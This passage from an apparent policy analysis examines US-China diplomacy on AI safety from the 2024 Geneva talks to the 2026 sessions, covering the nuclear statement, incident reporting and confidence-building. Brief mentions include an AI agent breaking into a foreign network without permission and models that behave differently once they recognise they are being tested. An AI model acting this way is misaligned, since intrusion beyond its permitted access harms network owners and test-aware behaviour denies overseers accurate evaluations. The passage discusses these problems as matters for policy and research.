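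A government can't pass on news of an incident until it hears about it, so even a perfect line between Washington and Beijing would not have shortened a delay like this. Existing reporting rules are too slow or cover the wrong people. A 2025 California law gave AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. China's cyber incident rules give operators of critical infrastructure only an hour, but they are written mainly for organisations whose own networks are affected. They fit the contractor in the scenario better than a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's network.

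Each government could fix this without the other's agreement. It could require AI developers to report within an hour when one of their agents enters a foreign network without permission, and to keep someone on duty who can shut the agent down. Bessent said on "The Axios Show" that the people at the labs "have to accept responsibility", but he described the government's reviews of their models as voluntary, Brown reports.

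## Do such statements help or hinder formal talks?

Leaders' statements have helped start formal talks on AI but have done little to sustain them. Biden and Xi promised talks at Woodside in November 2023, which led to a meeting in Geneva six months later. Officials did not hold a second session until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva, and only after Trump and Xi had promised talks again.

A statement helps mainly by giving officials permission to talk. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now researches AI safety, writes that signals from leaders provide "top-cover for practical engagement". An American official accused of being soft on China can reply that the president ordered the meeting. Permission may matter even more in Beijing. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), thinks even a limited official dialogue is worth having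 because it gives the Chinese side a "green light from the top".

A statement can also give the two sides an agenda and a few agreed words. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Officials who had already discussed what restraint looks like would be less likely to misread each other in this way.

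Such statements can also hinder formal talks. Chinese officials can treat the Lima sentence on nuclear decisions as the limit of what they will discuss and refuse questions about early warning. Leaders can announce a sentence without doing the harder work behind it. Talks that depend on a good relationship between the two presidents may stop if that relationship worsens. The leaders may also hand the subject to a ministry that cannot settle it.

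### Geneva, May 2024: one meeting, two agendas

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation at the Geneva meeting on 14 May 2024, according to the White House (2024). The Commerce Department also took part. The Chinese readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, names Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, as the Chinese co-chair. His delegation included the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

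The two governments published separate summaries. The Chinese wording below comes from CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which China's cabinet posted on its website.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Main aim | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | A global framework, with the United Nations as the main channel |
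| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed at Woodside |

Each government's readout includes its own complaint and leaves out the other's. Neither readout mentions a second meeting or nuclear weapons, although American officials later said the two sides had discussed nuclear weapons.

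Four people who attended the meeting said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan said in the same article that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda.

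Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the mismatch to personnel, since Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks and Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. China also sent its science and industry ministries, so the difference is clearer among the delegations' leaders than among the agencies. Both American leaders worked mainly on emerging technology, as Lucero noted in Project Syndicate in August 2024, while Yang's job was relations with the United States. Washington also brought the department that writes the export controls, so it probably expected the Chinese side to raise them.

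Several things prevented a second round. The presidents had promised that experts would meet, and one meeting fulfilled that promise. An American election was six months away, and a week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a Trump administration might suspend AI talks. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found the team "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. This better explains the lack of a second round in 2025 than in 2024, because the Biden administration had eight months after Geneva to arrange one itself.

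The Geneva talks may still have helped. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the official talks "modest" and the Lima affirmation the most significant of them. Sullivan calls Lima "a breaking of the seal". But the AI dialogue never met again after Geneva, so officials must have negotiated the Lima sentence through other contacts. Geneva at least let each side hear the other's position in full, and China's position on nuclear decisions changed within six months.

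### July 2024: an arms sale stops the nuclear talks

The nuclear talks of the same period ended over American arms sales to Taiwan, which were not on their agenda. On 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first arms-control consultations in almost five years. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it would hold off on discussing another round, saying that the arms sales had seriously damaged the political atmosphere. The State Department replied that China's approach undermined strategic stability.

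The suspension probably did less harm than it seemed to at the time. Two months earlier, Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department had said that China had not responded to the risk-reduction proposals Washington made in November. Beijing stopped a process that was already making no progress, and used the suspension to penalize Washington for arms sales.

Four months later Xi agreed to the Lima sentence. The talks had stalled well before anyone agreed on it, so it is hard to argue that the sentence replaced them, though a pessimist would say it did, since it let China appear responsible about nuclear weapons while refusing to discuss its own. It seems more likely that the leaders could still agree on a principle when their arms-control officials could not meet.

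This record supports Perry World House's view that concern about AI can bring modest progress on nuclear risk outside the usual arms-control formats. Such progress would not cover everything that the suspended consultations might have. In July 2026 China tested a missile over the Pacific for only the third time, after tests in the 1980s and 2024, and a statement about AI does not explain why China is expanding its nuclear forces.

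### The AI Dialogue sits with the trade talks

When official AI talks resumed in New York in September 2026, the trade negotiators ran them.

| | Geneva, 2024 | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American leads | Technology officials from the White House and State Department | Treasury secretary and trade representative |
| Chinese lead | A foreign ministry department head | A vice premier |
| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | Part of the economic and trade consultations |
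| Defence ministries and armed forces | None listed | None named |

The arrangement has advantages. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people, so he far outranks Yang Tao. The trade teams are also used to meeting, and in 2025 they met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur within six months, during a tariff war, whereas the AI experts of 2024 met once. The economic agencies have useful practices too. Kimmel notes that Washington asked for public comments on the new Board of Trade after the May summit, and suggests doing the same for AI safety, because much of the expertise is in companies and universities.

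The main drawback is that the trade teams cannot speak for the armed forces. If Bessent asked how long a Chinese officer has to check an AI-generated missile warning, He Lifeng would not know, or could not say, and would have to refer the question to the Central Military Commission. Xi chairs that body and is the only official in China with authority over both the trade team and the missile forces. Trump has the same authority over both in the United States. A question about military AI therefore has to go up to one president and down to the other's generals, unless the two leaders tell their militaries to join the talks.

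The Geneva talks also left out the militaries, so their absence did not begin with the move to the Treasury. But the move did remove the foreign ministry and State Department officials who normally handle arms control, and nuclear risk may be one of the easier subjects. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China to rate 12 possible AI topics. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample is very small and comes from one diplomat's contacts, but these officials have seen many such talks fail. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) likewise argues that the two countries could agree on measures to prevent military accidents without unrealistic limits on new technology.

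The trade setting also makes it harder to keep chips out of the safety talks. Kimmel wants export controls to stay in the economic channels that already handle them, which would protect the safety talks from the dispute that took over the Geneva meeting. But in 2026 the safety talks take place in the economic channel. The same people can discuss both chips and AI incidents, and either side can make progress on one depend on the other.

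The militaries have been moving separately and slowly. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said that he and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, The Watch reports. They still had to settle the details. Ten months later the September summit produced a promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, roughly what Hegseth had already announced. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) calls such announcements a "longstanding ritual" in relations between the two militaries.

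### Lonergan's case for confidence-building

Whether these talks look like a failure depends partly on what one expects of them. Lonergan judges the AI Dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, partly because they would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. She and Borghard had examined such measures for cyber operations in *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (2018), when experts were debating whether those operations would lead to accidental escalation and arms races.

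Her classification changes which failures matter. An arms-control agreement would be seriously flawed without an inspection regime, but nobody expects one from a confidence-building measure such as a telephone line, which fails completely if calls go unanswered. The AI Dialogue would therefore fail if it met only once, even if neither government broke a promise.

The Cold War offers some support for starting this way. The Atlantic Council considers confidence-building a successful part of American strategy and points out that it began with small steps after the Berlin and Cuban crises, such as the 1963 hotline. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. For example, crews were not to simulate attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Officers from both navies then met every year to review incidents.

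The best Cold War example of a modest text that led to stronger commitments is the non-binding Helsinki Final Act of 1975. It called for states in Europe to give 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. Follow-up conferences kept the states discussing the subject through years of very bad relations. In Stockholm in 1986, 11 years after Helsinki, the same states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days, and accepted inspections that they could not refuse. The follow-up meetings were probably necessary but not sufficient, since the largest concession came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power.

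There are good reasons to doubt that the pattern will repeat with China. The Stimson Center argues that American officials who cite US-Soviet agreements as a template gloss over fundamental differences, and that military talks with China become harder just when tension rises. Freeman and McFarland's title refers to a common Chinese complaint that crisis lines are like seat belts for speeding drivers. On this view, crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, and so encourage them to continue. Soviet admirals had less reason to object, because Soviet ships also followed American ones around the world.

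AI also lacks the shared evidence that made the naval talks work. When two ships nearly collided, both crews saw it, and both navies could bring photographs to the annual meeting. Only one government may know about an AI incident, and it may have learned of it from a company. Annual reviews would be much less useful if they covered only the incidents each side chose to reveal. Lonergan herself expects the nature of AI to bring new problems as well as new opportunities.

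### What should the talks take up first?

Talks meant to build confidence should start with subjects where neither side has to give up an advantage. Most of the American and Chinese experts who have written about the 2026 talks propose such subjects. Tsinghua CISS would start with misuse by non-state actors, particularly cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kimmel's two groups of experts, taken together, also rated these subjects highly for both feasibility and value.

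Singer would begin with methods for testing models for extreme risks, which Singer compares to crash-testing cars. China has more to contribute than it did in 2024. According to Singer, Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for such risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the Brookings event that China Daily covered, raised the harder technical problem of models that behave differently once they recognise that they are being tested. Engineers can exchange findings on this without either government promising to limit anything.

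Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin in November 2026 that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. That would be a bigger step because it would involve duties for American companies, and the Trump administration dislikes such duties.

The experts also name things that talks should leave out. Singer rejects any deal that trades chips for safety commitments and considers a grand bargain on AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. At the Brookings event, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations, and he suggested starting with standards, principles and guidelines.

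Nuclear command matters most for the risk of war, and Kimmel's former officials considered it feasible, but Tsinghua CISS does not put it first and the economic teams cannot discuss it properly. Starting with hackers and terrorists therefore makes sense only if the two governments set up a separate forum for nuclear questions. Otherwise the easy subjects will fill every agenda. Godek and Elmgren's proposal would avoid this by creating a coordinating group with separate civilian and military subgroups. Existing defence channels would handle military AI, and the subgroups could move at different speeds.

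### Does talking help Beijing more than Washington?

Some American critics oppose such talks on principle. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank, argues that the two countries' goals for the world order are "fundamentally at odds" and that Washington has been far too slow to accept this. If so, a shared vocabulary hides a conflict that will continue anyway. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said in May 2026 that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

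Other critics worry about how Beijing negotiates. Kimmel sets out their argument that long talks delay changes to the status quo, which often suits China, and that taking part lets China look like a "responsible power" while giving up little. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and was in Geneva, doubts China's claims that it is not seeking human-level AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind, asks for allowances, and gets terms that Washington later regrets, as with China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Even at Anthropic, which has supported diplomacy, some people fear that Beijing could use talks to hamper American companies.

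Former officials on the other side of the debate say that Washington learns from the talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chu asked whether Americans wanted to give up the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

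Chu's argument should persuade American sceptics, but it would also give a Chinese security official a good reason to avoid talks. The two governments would learn different things from the same meeting. American companies and agencies publish a lot about how they govern AI, so Chinese officials gain little by asking about it, while American officials could learn a good deal about how Beijing makes decisions. Technical knowledge would mostly flow to China, because American models are ahead. Washington therefore does best in talks about procedures and worst in talks about how models work.

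Singer's limits roughly follow this line. The two sides could compare how they organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but should not explain the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or share specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. These limits address the fear of leaks fairly well but do little about delay or prestige. A government can limit delay by setting deadlines and continuing to act at home, as Washington did when it issued new chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing has already had three summits with Trump in 2026, so a meeting of engineers adds very little to its prestige.

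### What unofficial talks have added

Experts continued their dialogues after officials stopped talking. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue held 11 rounds between 2019 and January 2025, according to Brookings (2025), meeting in person in third countries and online during the pandemic. Participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, which led to the lists of terms described earlier. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, counted 12 such dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* lists their subjects, including loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and confidence-building measures.

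Some participants know the armed forces well. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, attended a separate closed-door meeting in Thailand in May 2024, the same month as the Geneva talks. He and a former senior official asked DefenseScoop (2024) to hold its report until the meeting ended. This was sensible, because participants who expect their remarks to be reported will keep to the official position.

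David Edelman, an MIT researcher and former government official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, said on the Brookings podcast that such dialogues let governments deny any connection with an idea that turns out badly. He added that experts can hold the "100-hour dialogues" and write the 50-page studies that officials have no time for. The paired essays by Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang are an example of this work. Officials could have used them at the September summit, though nothing in the published texts shows that anyone did.

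It is hard to say how much these dialogues have influenced policy. The Brookings-Tsinghua group had discussed military AI for five years before Lima, and AsiaOne reports that its work helps inform official discussions. Sullivan, however, credits the Lima agreement to a year of government negotiation. Unofficial talks may have made the idea familiar in Beijing, but they did not keep the official dialogue going after Geneva.

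Unofficial experts may also be too hopeful. In Kimmel's poll, the six Track 2 and AI safety participants thought progress was more feasible on nearly every subject than the seven former officials did. The participants may know more about the technology, but the former officials know better how often promising ideas fail in interagency meetings. Unofficial experts also cannot disclose how a warning system works, promise that someone will answer a call, or order anyone to change a procedure. Chan's remark about a green light also applies, because Chinese officials will treat an unofficial proposal as a research paper until a leader endorses it.

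### When a statement has led to continuing talks

The 2015 hacking agreement is the most useful comparison because its text specified that ministers would hold a dialogue by the end of that year and then twice a year.

| Statement | Follow-up it specified | Official sessions that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking agreement, September 2015 | Ministers, by the end of 2015 and then twice a year | Three by December 2016; a fourth under a new name in October 2017 |
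| Woodside, November 2023 | Talks between government experts, with no date | One, in Geneva |
| Lima, November 2024 | None | None on AI until 2026 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks between governments, with no date | One, in New York |
| Washington, September 2026 | One exchange in or by November | Unclear |

A schedule seems to help. The cyber talks kept to theirs for more than a year and continued in a reduced form under the next president. They stopped after 2017, as the two governments moved towards a trade war, so a schedule was not enough once both had lost interest. The maritime safety talks have lasted much longer, with interruptions, because naval officers on both sides benefit from them.

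A planned summit can partly substitute for a schedule of talks. Hass argued in July 2026 that Trump and Xi had created an expectation of progress by announcing AI talks in May when they knew they would meet again in September. The officials met only three days before Xi's visit began, which left little time to prepare. Hass's other lesson from Geneva was that diplomats must align the two agendas before talks begin. Summit deadlines make that harder, and they disappear when the presidents meet less often.

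Sheehan hoped the November session would turn the exchange into a "structured ongoing dialogue". Trump and Xi could do much of this in Miami with two sentences, one naming the months of the next two sessions and the officials responsible for the agenda, and the other telling each defence ministry to send a representative.
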